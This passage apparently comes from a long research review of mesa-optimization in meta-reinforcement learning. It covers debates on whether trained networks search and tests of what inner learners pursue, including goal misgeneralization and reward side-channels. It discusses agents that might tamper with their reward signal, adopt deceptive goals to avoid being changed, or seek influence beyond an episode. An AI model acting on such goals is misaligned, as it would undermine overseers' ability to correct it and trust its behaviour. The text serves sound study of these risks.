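The post was very popular, which annoyed Rohin Shah, a safety researcher trained in reinforcement learning. He argued that anyone with basic knowledge of the field would have predicted its result. The best policy in a bandit task has to keep track of past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so a trained network will keep track of past rewards. Similarly, an agent that plays the video game Pong looks at where the ball is before it moves the paddle, but people don't describe this as the emergence of a learning algorithm. In Shah's view, both agents simply respond to what they observe, and the bandit result sounds more impressive because researchers call the programs that solve bandits "learning algorithms".

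His conclusion was that the results should not change anyone's mind about mesa-optimization. One can write this with Bayes' rule. Let S be the hypothesis that a trained network contains a search. Then

new odds of S = old odds of S × P(results | S) / P(results | not S)

The results are evidence of search only if a network that searches was more likely to produce them than one that doesn't. On the two-lever machine, the simple tally already earns as many coins as any policy can, so a high score doesn't make search more likely. Shah also considered using "mesa-optimization" to mean that a trained policy learns without further weight updates. He couldn't imagine how an intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning could fail to do that. On that view, the probability was already close to 1 before anyone read the paper, so the results again give no reason to change it.

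When a commenter questioned the assumption that training finds near-optimal policies, Shah agreed that it has caveats. Guarantees exist for small problems with unlimited exploration, but a neural network can get stuck or be unable to express the best policy, and researchers mostly publish the runs that worked. He still thought the optimal policy was the best first guess of what training would find. He said that someone who had expected training to fail on the bandits could reasonably learn something from its success, though he would find that expectation odd for such an easy task.

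Shah seems clearly right about search. His argument is weaker if he means that theory predicts everything of interest in these papers. Theory doesn't predict that most networks would miss the maximum score on the Harlow task, or that RL² would fall short of the Gittins method on the largest bandit. How reliably training produces a good inner learner is an empirical question, and the experiments provided evidence about it.

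Evan Hubinger, first author on "Risks from Learned Optimization", also thought that the post contained no new evidence for mesa-optimization, because the experiments didn't reveal the models' internal structure. He had still upvoted it to encourage people to engage with academic papers. Scholl asked how this fitted with the 2019 paper, which had called meta-RL the closest thing to mesa-optimization in existing research. The two positions are compatible, because a network can be the best available candidate before anyone has checked whether it is a mesa-optimizer, and Hubinger had already taken the 2016 results into account when he wrote the paper.

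### Replies from Gwern and Scholl

Before Shah joined in, the commenter Nevan Wichers had pointed out that the network might be following a crude heuristic rather than searching. For example, it could usually choose the image that had brought the most reward in the last ten steps and otherwise choose at random. Wichers also saw nothing special about the reward input, which the policy receives as one more observation.

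The writer Gwern answered that the networks do better than just playing the recent winner. That rule is suboptimal, and it would need only one unit to store which arm is winning, whereas many units in the trained networks fluctuate during a task. Gwern cited work by Ortega, Rabinowitz and others as evidence that the networks' memory holds sufficient statistics, which amount to a belief state.

Mikulik and colleagues' later comparison with ideal players supported Gwern on small bandits. But Gwern observed that once a network has these statistics, a fairly simple rule can turn them into a choice. On the two-lever machine, the rule only has to check whether the tally is above zero. Gwern's reply therefore rebuts Wichers's particular heuristic, but not his main point that nobody had shown that the network was searching.

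Scholl replied to Shah that he found it hard to believe the 2018 paper's researchers had been surprised by something elementary, since all but one of them had also published on machine learning. Shah accepted this as evidence against his claim that the result was obvious to experts. Scholl then argued that OpenAI had described a similar inner learner in similar terms, and had tested whether it was model-free or planned by looking ahead. The results favoured planning, which sounded to Scholl like search.

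He had mixed up two papers. The test he meant, the two-step task, and the passage he quoted about a "full-fledged reinforcement learning algorithm" inside the network both come from the 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues at DeepMind. Duan and colleagues, the group with the OpenAI connection, ran no such test. Both groups said their networks had learned to learn, but only Wang and colleagues had any evidence of model-based behaviour, and a running tally could explain that evidence just as well.

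Scholl also couldn't see how Duan and colleagues' maze agent finds the target so reliably without searching for it. But "search" can mean exploring the maze or a process inside the network. An agent can find the exit of many mazes by following the left-hand wall, without ever comparing two routes. Duan's agent does take a shorter path on its second walk through a maze, so it must remember something about the first, but that could be a map of the maze or just a few useful turns.

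Scholl's argument from the brain is better. Suppose that the prefrontal cortex is a meta-RL system, as the 2018 paper proposes, and that people use it to search through possible actions. Then meta-RL has produced a system that searches at least once, and larger artificial systems might also learn to search even if the 2016 networks didn't. The argument also assumes, though he didn't discuss this, that training by dopamine made the cortex able to search. Evolution might have wired in much of that ability directly.

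Scholl joked that he was becoming a "search panpsychist", because almost any interesting process could look like search or like a pile of thermostats, depending on how one viewed it. Shah replied that if "search" is that broad, every generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment can provide evidence for or against this.

### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, responded to Scholl's post by dividing mesa-optimization into two kinds. In mesa-search, the kind covered by the 2019 definition, the trained model searches through options and picks one that scores well. In mesa-control, the model steers towards a goal by responding to what it observes, without comparing options, much as a thermostat switches on the heating when a room is cold.

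Demski agreed with Wichers that the meta-RL results showed no sign of mesa-search. Mesa-control sounds less concerning, because a controller need not use a model of the world to plan strategically. But he thought that an inner reinforcement learner would be more worrying than a thermostat even if it didn't search. It could adapt to new situations and produce behaviour not seen in training, and if it was model-based, it might eventually model its overseers and the training process. Another commenter doubted that search and control would be clearly distinct in practice. A network made only of controllers might approximate a search rather well, just as simple linear estimates can give good approximate solutions to many problems that calculus solves exactly.

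### Why an inner learner appears at all

Demski found it a bit absurd that training would produce a second learner inside the network, since the programmers had already supplied a sophisticated reinforcement learning algorithm that could just fill in accurate values. He suggested two explanations. If rewards are rare, an inner learner could use its own reward function to get more frequent feedback. Or the outer loop might learn too slowly, and an inner learner could adjust its learning speed to the situation. He thought the second explanation was more likely.

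An inner reward function would be something like a mesa-objective, while a faster learning rate implies nothing about goals. The experiments support the learning-rate explanation, since the inner learners adapted much faster than the outer loop and changed how fast they learned when payoffs became volatile. Neither 2016 group looked for an inner reward function.

Commenters added other reasons why the inner loop can learn faster than the outer one. One pointed out that the outer loop can only record what it learns about a machine by moving the weights in small steps, and the weights for "left is good" may be a long way from those for "right is good". A recurrent network can jump from one memory state to another after a single pull. Another commenter argued that the inner learner can be fast because it only has to handle one family of tasks. OpenAI had trained a recurrent network to control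 a robot hand called Dactyl, and the network could adjust to a new hand within a few movements. It would be useless for playing a video game, whereas the general algorithm that trained it could learn either task.

Hubinger's reason was that the outer loop can't use the result of an action until the agent has taken it. If choosing well requires computation on what the agent has seen so far, the network has to do that computation itself, because the outer loop's update will come too late to help with that choice.

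This set off an argument about the word "learning". One commenter objected that an outer loop could update the weights after every step. To him, learning meant a change that carries over to the next step, and by then the outer loop could already have made the same change in the weights. He accepted that whatever happens within one step might be clever, but he wouldn't call it learning. He proposed that everyone either stop using the word or reserve it for weight updates.

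Hubinger said he had been vague on purpose, because his point held for any kind of computation that good choices require. He gave the example of a language model, which has to work out from the prompt what the writer is trying to do before it can predict the next word. The commenter accepted that this is learning in the everyday sense, but pointed out that a task can require such learning without requiring an inner *reinforcement learning* algorithm, which is what Demski had asked about.

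Shah's answer changed in a similar way. When he first read Demski's post, he was fairly confident that the networks were not learning through changes in their activations. After Scholl asked him to clarify, he agreed that they were learning in this way if "learning" covers any use of past observations. He also agreed that "conditioning on observations" and "a separate learning algorithm" were both reasonable descriptions, though his view of the experiments had not changed.

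### From good predictions to learning

Demski had noticed that the reinforcement learning results got far more attention as signs of mesa-optimization than GPT-3 did, even though GPT-3 also improves when its input contains examples. He thought this was because text prediction sounds harmless and reinforcement learning sounds like pursuing goals. He saw no reason why the inner learner should be more agent-like in one case than in the other.

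GPT-3 does lack a recurrent memory, and has to work everything out again from the text so far. In the comments, one participant devised a game to show that this could matter. A player picks a secret number z, announces f(z), and later has to reveal z. The function f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A recurrent network can keep z in its memory, but a network whose only input is the record of the game can't recover z from f(z). The participant then conceded that the difference disappears if the network draws z from random digits in its input, because it can then work out z from the record.

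To show how gradually ordinary prediction turns into learning, Demski used the weather:

- Rain always lasts exactly two days, so a predictor only has to remember one rule.
- Rain tends to continue. A single wet day now makes the predictor expect another, which already looks a little like learning from one example.
- The longer the rain has lasted, the likelier it is to go on. Performance on rainy days keeps improving with more wet days in the input, even with frozen weights.
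- The rules themselves drift. Sometimes wet and dry days alternate, and sometimes long spells become more likely to end. The predictor has to work out which pattern currently holds.

At some point on this scale, a general method of adapting may be easier to acquire than a separate response to every pattern. Demski wanted to reserve the term "mesa-learning" for that general method. Below that point, the network does what commenters called task location, meaning it can already handle each possible task and only has to identify which one it faces. As Demski read an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist, GPT-3 doesn't learn arithmetic from the examples in its prompt and probably just identifies the current task as arithmetic.

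One commenter firmly classified the bandit networks as task location, which fits the two-lever machine, where the network has to tell two possible situations apart. The distinction matters for safety because a network that only locates tasks is limited to abilities it acquired in training, which testers have some hope of listing, while a network that learns new tasks as it runs may gain abilities that nobody tested. The boundary is blurred, and Demski said he had no idea which side the reinforcement learning examples fell on.

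He had originally called the emergence of inner learners significant evidence that mesa-optimization was already common in machine learning. After the discussion, he also edited his post to call it a small amount of evidence, and admitted that he hadn't read the paper closely enough to see that the tasks were as simple as bandits. But thinking about the scale had still made him expect inner alignment problems to be common, rather than the rare and sudden event he had previously imagined. He now saw a continuous path from good prediction to powerful inner learning, and no reason for systems to stop partway along it. This also gave him some comfort, because problems that appear early, in moderately capable systems, give researchers time to work on them. Shah called the revised view reasonable and couldn't see how else one would think about it.

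So the experiment contributed little to Demski's change of mind, which came mostly from an argument that he could have made without it.

### Networks that were meant to learn

Scholl stressed that Botvinick's group had not been trying to build a system that learns to learn, but the 2016 papers suggest otherwise. Wang and colleagues describe their key idea as training a recurrent network "in such a way that the recurrent network comes to implement its own" reinforcement learning procedure. Duan and colleagues treat the agent's learning process as the thing to be optimized, and write that they set up the training to encourage a fast learner.

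Botvinick's account may still be accurate, since researchers can discover an effect by accident and then write a paper about producing it deliberately. "Spontaneous" can also just mean that nobody programmed the inner learning rule, which is true. But these experiments are a biased sample for estimating how often inner learners appear when nobody wants one, because the researchers arranged the tasks, the memory and the reward input to produce one. Without the reward input, the networks did no better than chance.

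### Do ordinary agents meet the conditions?

Conjecture's 2023 post in effect answers this objection by arguing that these conditions are the default in reinforcement learning. Two of its four conditions are that observations correlate with reward and with past actions, which lets the agent work out whether it is getting closer to something valuable and whether its own actions brought it there. The other two are a lasting memory, which lets the agent build up this information, and a distribution of tasks, which makes the information useful because a fixed sequence of actions would be enough for a single task.

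The post responds to the missing reward input by arguing that bandits are unusual, since a bandit player sees only its payoffs, while a robot or a game character can usually see that it has reached its target. Conjecture also notes that a network without memory can learn to store information in its surroundings, though this is harder to train.

The weak point in the argument is its condition about tasks. Conjecture counts a single maze as a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from a random position, if its memory starts in a random state, or if it chooses its actions partly at random. For example, an agent might start on a random square in a corridor of five squares, with the target always at the right-hand end. The agent has a memory and can see which square it is on. This setup meets all four conditions, but the best policy is to step right every time. The agent has nothing to find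 out, so training gives no advantage to an inner learner.

The target could instead be at either end with equal probability, hidden until the agent steps on it. The agent starts in the middle and walks the corridor twice, with the target in the same place both times. The first walk takes two steps if it guesses the right end and six if it doesn't, so four on average. An agent that forgets everything between walks needs another four on average. An agent that remembers where the target was needs only two, which brings the average total to six steps instead of eight, so in this case the outer loop does favour an inner learner.

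Duan and colleagues had stated a stricter condition in 2016. Their agent has to adapt "as long as different strategies are required for different MDPs", where an MDP (Markov decision process) is one task. The random starting position doesn't meet this condition. Even the stricter condition isn't quite sufficient, because an agent that could see the target from the start would walk to it without having to learn where it is. Training rewards an inner learner when some fact varies between trials, affects which action is best, and only becomes known through experience.

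The claim about "almost every" agent is therefore too strong, but a weaker version looks right. Useful systems mostly work where important facts are hidden, such as how slippery a floor is or what a customer wants, so training them will often produce an inner learner even if the engineers didn't ask for one. This learner can be as simple as the one remembered bit in the corridor example.

Conjecture's worry is that larger inner learners will plan. Apart from agents that behave as if they plan and the theory of the prefrontal cortex, its main reason is a formula taken from Ortega and colleagues:

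P(a | past) = Σ_θ P(a | θ, past) P(θ | past)

Here θ stands for the hidden facts about the task, and P(a | θ, past) is the probability that a is the best action if those facts are known. An agent could approximate the sum by imagining a few likely versions of the world, working out the best action in each, and weighing the answers, which would resemble planning.

This is the formula for Thompson sampling, which a network learns when it imitates an expert who knows the task. Agents trained on reward don't generally follow it, as Wang and colleagues showed with an eleven-armed bandit. The equation for the value of a belief describes these agents correctly. It also involves many possible futures, so Conjecture's comparison with planning still holds. But a network can store the solution as a rule, and Conjecture itself acknowledges that agents might learn heuristics that approximate the whole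 sum at once.

### Which disagreements were about words

Much of the dispute was about definitions. Shah, Hubinger and Demski all came to accept that the networks adapt with frozen weights and that nobody had shown that they search. They disagreed about whether to call the adaptation "learning" and whether a mesa-optimizer has to search or only has to steer. No experiment could settle either question, or whether a maze with a random starting position is one task or many. An experiment could, however, show whether training on that maze produces an agent that adapts.

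The disagreements about evidence were narrower. Scholl gave weight to the brain as a case where this kind of training led to search, while Shah wanted evidence from inside the trained networks. Demski and Conjecture expected more capable inner learners to become more dangerous, which the bandit results couldn't confirm or rule out. People who agreed on all of this could still disagree about the risk. In the comments on Demski's post, one participant guessed an 85% chance that inner alignment problems would be so difficult that people couldn't fix them for about 40 years. Shah put about 90% on there being no such problems or on people being able to fix them in that time, though both said they had made their numbers up.

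## 2019 to 2023: tests of what small inner learners pursue

Whether or not the bandit networks search, one can ask what their learning is for. They receive their last reward as an input and adapt to it, and at least four accounts of this fit their behaviour in training:

- The inner learner pursues the observed reward. It steers towards high numbers on its reward input, whatever produces them.
- It uses the observed reward only as evidence about the task. It steers towards something else, such as coins, and the number helps it find them.
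- It pursues a proxy that training fixed in its weights, such as red objects in the maze where every door was red.
- It has no goal worth the name. It follows a rule, like the tally for the two-lever machine, and calling this a goal adds nothing to the predictions.

These cases call for different precautions. An agent that pursues the number has a reason to tamper with whatever produces it. If an agent treats the number as evidence, a false number merely misleads it, so correcting the signal also corrects its behaviour. If an agent pursues a fixed proxy, correcting the signal may not change its behaviour.

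### Hubinger's side-channel test

In September 2019, three months after "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger published *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of experiments that he thought people could already run. One of them, "reward side-channels", has three steps:

1. Train an agent by reinforcement learning, with its last reward as part of what it observes.
2. After training, alter the observed reward so that it no longer matches the original.
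3. Measure how far the agent goes on optimizing the original reward and how far it switches to the new one.

Both 2016 groups had already taken the first step. Hubinger also wanted to compare the agent with one that never sees its reward and one that sees in advance the reward each available action would bring. He suggested giving the agent an LSTM or a transformer so it could add up rewards over several steps. Possible extensions were adding noise to the reward input or scrambling it with a random neural network.

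The test was meant to show whether a model's goal is internalized or modelled, a distinction from the 2019 paper. If the goal is internalized, training has written the goal itself into the weights. If it is modelled, the network's model of the world includes some representation of what training rewards, and training has made the network's objective point to that representation. The difference is a bit like that between a shopper who has memorized a list and one who buys whatever is on the note on the fridge. If someone changes the note, only the second shopper buys different items.

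Hubinger similarly predicted that an agent with a purely internalized goal would keep optimizing the old reward or do badly on both, while an agent with a purely modelled goal would do badly on the old reward and well on the new one. He divided modelled goals into corrigible and deceptive ones. If the goal is corrigible, the agent's objective really is whatever the modelled goal points to. If it is deceptive, the agent follows what it has modelled only to avoid being changed.

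A commenter on the post pointed out that "RL agent" can mean either an agent trained by reinforcement learning or an agent that maximizes a reward it receives as input. The commenter suspected that an agent trained by reinforcement learning is less likely to maximize such a reward if it never sees its rewards in training. Hubinger replied that he only meant the first sense, and that the second seemed confused to him.

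A search found no published run of this test, though someone may well have done it. The closest work is a 2018 dopamine simulation by Wang and colleagues, which predates the proposal. In it, a frozen network's preferences followed a false input. That would count as a modelled goal by Hubinger's criterion, but a very simple bandit shows why this conclusion would be premature.

### An inverted display

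In this thought experiment, a network has learned to play the two-lever machine perfectly, with levers that pay out 90% and 10% of the time. The network learns about payoffs only from a display, which showed 1 for a coin and 0 for nothing during training. At test time, someone inverts the display so that it shows 0 for a coin and 1 for nothing.

Suppose the left lever is the good one and the network tries it first. Most likely a coin drops and the display shows 0. Before the pull, each lever had an even chance of being the good one. In training, a good lever showed 0 on 10% of pulls and a bad one on 90%, so the probability that left is good is now

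P(left is good | 0) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

The network therefore moves to the right lever. This lever pays out on 10% of pulls, so the display shows 1 on the other 90%. Each 1 makes the right lever look better, so the network settles there. Over 100 pulls, the display adds up to about 89.4, as it did in training, while the machine pays out about 10.6 coins.

An agent that pursues the displayed number would do exactly this. After the first 0, it expects an average reading of 0.82 from the right lever and 0.18 from the left. An agent that pursues coins and trusts the display would calculate the same two figures as chances of a coin and make the same choice. The tally would also make that choice, without calculating either figure.

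Hubinger's other possible result, in which the agent keeps pursuing the old reward, can't happen on this machine. An inverted display gives exactly the same readings when the left lever is good as a normal display gives when the right lever is good. The network has no other information, so it can't tell the two cases apart, however it stores its goal.

The agent's behaviour can keep matching the old reward only if it has another clue. If the better lever was always green in training, for example, the network might have learned to pull the green lever and ignore the display. It would then still collect 90 coins with the display inverted, and an experimenter might conclude that it had internalized the original reward. Repainting the levers would show that it was following the colour.

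A useful version of the test therefore has to let the agent observe its results independently of the reward input. But an agent that can observe its results has less need for the reward input and may never learn to use it.

### A button that only raises the number

Inverting the display can't distinguish an agent that pursues the number from one that uses it as evidence about coins, because either agent has to find the lever that looks best. A better test would offer a high number without a coin, for example through a button that uses up one pull and makes the display show 1 but never pays out. The agent would also need to see whether a coin has dropped. Otherwise, an agent that wants coins might press the button, mistaking the 1 for a sign of a coin.

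| The inner learner | Inverted display, coins out of sight | Button, once the agent has seen what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the displayed number | Settles on the 10% lever | Presses it, since 1 beats an average of 0.9 |
| Uses the number as evidence about coins | Settles on the 10% lever | Leaves it alone |
| Pursues a proxy, such as green levers | Pulls the green lever, whatever the display shows | Leaves it alone, unless it is green |
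| Follows a rule without a goal | Settles on the 10% lever, if the rule is the tally | Depends on how the rule happens to extend to buttons |

This shows what each account predicts, but training on machines without a button doesn't determine which prediction comes true. The outer loop scores weights by the return they earn on the histories that come up in training. Let H be the set of those histories, and π_W(a | h) the probability that a network with weights W takes action a after history h. Then

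if π_V(a | h) = π_W(a | h) for every h in H, then J(V) = J(W)

No history in H contains a button, so two networks can play the levers identically and get the same score from the outer loop, even if one would press a button constantly and the other never would. Each network uses the same weights for levers and buttons, so what it learned about levers will affect what it does with a button. The objective does not determine that behaviour, which depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the details of training. The theory of Bayes-optimal play does not predict it either, because the theory describes the best strategy for the training tasks, which contain no buttons.

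Adding the button to training would not answer the question, because the network's behaviour would mainly show what the experimenter had rewarded. If the outer loop rewards coins, pressing the button wastes a pull, so the network learns to avoid it. If the outer loop rewards the displayed number, as it does in standard meta-RL, where the two are the same signal, the network learns to press it.

### An agent that ignores its penalties

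The best evidence on these questions comes from an agent that Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind built for another purpose, to learn by watching another player (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). In their simulated worlds, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It gains 1 point for the right next sphere and loses 1 for a wrong one, and the first sphere of an episode always counts as right. The order works in both directions, so with n spheres a random guess at the order is correct with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

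The agent had an LSTM memory of 512 units, and its weights stayed fixed during tests. It received its own reward as an input, a feature that Bhoopchand and colleagues took from the 2016 papers. During training, a scripted expert visited the spheres in the right order and disappeared from view at random moments. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the route afterwards. An additional training signal shaped its memory to represent where the expert was, but the agent received no reward specifically for following.

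In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere. The first author, Rohin Shah, had argued in 2020 that the bandit results shouldn't change anyone's mind. They tested each type of partner with 100 random seeds in worlds with five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next and did far worse than a random policy, while standing still would usually have earned 0 or 1.

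The agent still found its way around obstacles easily. When the researchers flipped its view upside down instead, it got stuck. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" only for the first kind of failure, where the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something the designers didn't intend.

This is evidence that the agent doesn't pursue its observed reward, since its input included the penalties. The obvious alternative is that it pursues a proxy, such as copying whatever route it sees. Bhoopchand and colleagues also found that the agent kept repeating a wrong route after its partner had disappeared, so the proxy can't simply be staying close to the partner.

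But the agent might have a bad belief instead of a bad goal. The experts in training were nearly perfect. If a Bayesian learner gives zero probability to a misleading partner, it will never conclude that its partner is misleading, however many penalties it receives. It could care only about reward and still keep following its partner, because it assumes that following earns reward. Both explanations predict the same path through the environment.

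Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals in terms of behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does well at the corresponding task, whether or not it represents the goal internally. They do require that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would teach it to do so. It isn't obvious that this agent meets that requirement, because in the trajectories that Bhoopchand and colleagues published, it couldn't solve the task without a partner, and with an anti-expert it would have had to work out the order for itself.

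### When the agent learned to use its reward

Another experiment by Bhoopchand and colleagues suggests what made the difference. They trained an agent on a single easy kind of world, small and flat with four spheres, and tracked how much it depended on the expert:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the three A's are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, not at all, and for the first half only. If the agent can only follow the expert, it scores about E, 0 and E/2, which gives 0.75. If it also remembers the route, it scores E, 0 and E, which gives 1. An agent that doesn't need the expert gets about the same score in all three cases, which gives 0.

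During training, the measure rose to 0.75 and then to nearly 1, then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to try different orders and stick with the one that worked. Without an expert, the reward is the only sign that an order is right, so by then the agent must have been using the reward it observed.

The agent that Shah and colleagues tested never reached this stage. An automatic curriculum made its worlds harder whenever it became good at copying, so copying remained the best it could do. Both agents received their reward as an input, but only the independent agent learned to rely on it during training. It would be interesting to pair the independent agent with an anti-expert, since it has learned to use penalties but, like the other agent, has never had a partner that misled it.

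Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a memory unit inside their agents that becomes active when the agent is in a sphere, regardless of the reward. This is consistent with an agent that tracks its route more than its score, but the evidence is weak because other units could easily encode the reward.

### Proxies in simpler settings

Both papers suggest training with more varied partners. Shah and colleagues tested the value of variety in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it after training, the agent mostly ran past it to the end. They also made the coin invisible, and the agent's score hardly changed, so it probably picked up coins only by accident. Training with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins wherever they were.

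This experiment is a real version of the red-door maze, and a much clearer example of a proxy than the anti-expert. The coin was visible in both training and testing, so the agent's behavior is hard to attribute to a mistaken belief about hidden facts. Even if one describes the agent as "believing" that the reward is at the end of the level, that belief would function as a goal.

The same thing can happen with goals that a model picks up from its input. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns in an expression and then evaluates it. When the expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right questions. When the expression had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it would ask "What's 6?" before answering, even though its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the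 values.

No weights changed here, so the mistake came from the inner learner. All ten examples in the prompt fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask something first, then answer". In CoinRun, the outer loop's training data had too little variety, while here the examples in the prompt had too little. A system with two levels of learning can therefore end up with the wrong goal at either level, and a more varied training distribution doesn't stop a one-sided prompt from causing this.

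Most of these examples don't show how common the problem is because, as Shah and colleagues say, they designed many of them to produce it. The anti-expert case is more informative about this because it comes from an agent that other researchers had trained for their own purposes.

### Influence beyond the current episode

Hubinger's list included another test relevant to meta-RL. The experimenter gives an agent a way to raise its reward in the next episode and checks whether the agent uses it. Safety proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, rely on agents that care only about the current episode, so Hubinger wanted to know which kinds of training produce agents that look further ahead.

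Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a close relative of this question. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the learning rule counted only the current reward. An agent trained this way should defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

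They then added population-based training, in which many learners play side by side and the program periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, and the program ranked learners by their reward in a single round. But learners that had cooperated in the previous round earned more in the ranked round, so the program tended to copy cooperators.

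More surprisingly, learners cooperated even when the program copied them after every round, which left it no period longer than one round to optimize over. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between rounds, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, can fail in the same way without a population of learners. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

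Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so another learner benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most settings, although it still reached up to 20% with ten learners and copying after every round. In a toy model of a news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further, and context swapping didn't work well there.

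This experiment has a serious limitation as a test of inner learners. The whole policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. It has no memory and receives no reward as input, so it can't adapt while its weights are fixed. Krueger and colleagues use "inner loop" to mean ordinary training. Their result shows that an outer process can select for influence over the future even though nobody wrote that into the objective.

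A commenter on Hubinger's post had described an extreme case in which a program scrambles an agent's weights whenever the agent fails an episode and leaves them alone when it succeeds. The commenter expected that, over a long enough time, this would lead to an agent that tries to succeed in future episodes too, but doubted that this would be an inner alignment failure, because the agent does what the scheme as a whole selects for. Hubinger agreed that it could be considered an outer alignment problem, and thought it was an important safety concern either way.

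RL² deliberately trains agents to look beyond the current episode by scoring whole trials in the outer loop. A gradient step based on one trial's return gives the agent no credit for benefits in later trials, so it doesn't reward investing in the next one. But if the machines kept some trace of how the last player had left them, and the engineers also copied their most successful networks, a habit of leaving the machine in good order could spread just as cooperation did.

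### Turner's argument

Selection that can produce an unintended preference for future benefits might also produce a preference for reward itself, but in July 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is unlikely. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This definition is behavioural, so such an agent needn't represent reward explicitly or search for it.

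Turner's main example is an AI that learns to put rubbish in a bin. Whenever it succeeds, a person presses a button, and the training program strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Those computations were about rubbish, so the AI becomes better at recognizing and picking up rubbish. If it later works out that the button causes these updates, it could press the button itself, but its training has given it no reason to. Pressing would only make it more likely to press again. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something an agent must want, with "cognition-updater".

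One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that correlates with reward, as in the red-door maze. He also draws an analogy to evolution, though Byrnes and Pope have pointed out weaknesses in it.

Another objection comes from theorems showing that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but those theorems assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner compares this to a person whose learning process would force them into drug addiction because drugs are extremely rewarding. People can avoid addiction by never trying the drugs, and he expects capable agents to avoid their reward buttons similarly.

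He accepts that a reward optimizer is possible. If an agent already thinks about reward when it acts, and those thoughts lead to success, training will strengthen them. He thinks that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and that capable agents may come to care about it as a secondary matter. In a note added in September 2023, he limits the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include those used to train the 2016 agents.

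### The reply from meta-RL

In October 2024, a commenter in a discussion titled *When is reward ever the optimization target?* argued that the claim fails even there, because of meta-learning. The commenter compared two networks trained with the same model-free method on a two-armed bandit. A network without inputs learns to pull the left arm. If the arms then swap payoffs, it keeps pulling left, and further training takes a long time to undo the habit. Turner's description fits this network well. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times after the swap, gets nothing, and switches with its weights frozen.

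The commenter concluded that the outer method had produced an inner algorithm "for which reward *is* the optimization target", even though the outer method has no model of the environment and no plan to maximize anything. Whether this happens depends on the tasks, the data and the amount of training, and the commenter cited the cultural-transmission work as a good example. That work supports the point, since one of its agents learned to rely on its reward and another ignored it.

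The commenter identifies a real gap in Turner's argument. Turner asks why an agent early in training would start thinking about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room. The comparison doesn't work for a bandit player, because the last reward is its most useful input and the colour of the walls is useless to it. Training will strengthen this agent's computations about reward for the same reason Turner gives, which is that they come before success. The commenter is also right that one can't infer what the inner learner optimizes from the type of outer loop.

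But switching arms doesn't make the network a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. An agent that uses rewards as evidence of where the coins are would also switch, and so would a rule with no goal. The commenter suggests replacing the trained network with a simple rule that repeats the last action if past rewards add up to more than five and otherwise changes it. If such a rule can replace the network, we can't conclude from the network's choices that it contains a planner that aims at reward.

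Turner's definition needs a situation in which getting reward differs from doing the task, and in the swapped bandit they are the same. The anti-expert case comes closer because following the partner conflicts with earning points, and the agent chose to follow. But it was choosing between a familiar routine and points, and it could not take points without doing the task. Only something like the button would offer that option.

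Another participant in the thread explained that the answer affects which precautions designers need to take. If capable agents optimize their reward, designers have to secure the reward signal against tampering and make the reward function much more robust, because strong optimizers will find its flaws. If agents don't optimize their reward, these precautions are less urgent, and the proxies they learn in training matter more. Small recurrent agents provide limited evidence on this question because most have no concept of a reward signal that they could tamper with, whereas later language models can at least describe one.

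## 2019 to 2026: looking for learning rules and search inside trained agents

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether an agent searches, so some researchers have looked inside trained networks. For each system they have studied, one can ask whether it adapts with its weights fixed, whether anyone has found the learning rule or search it runs, and whether it represents an objective.

### An agent that adapts within minutes

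The inner learners of 2016 handled slot machines and small mazes. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team reports the same kind of learning on a much larger scale. Its agent, AdA, acts in simulated 3D worlds with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal, defined as a condition on the state of the world, and may have rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. When the designers hide these rules, the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can use up an object it needs.

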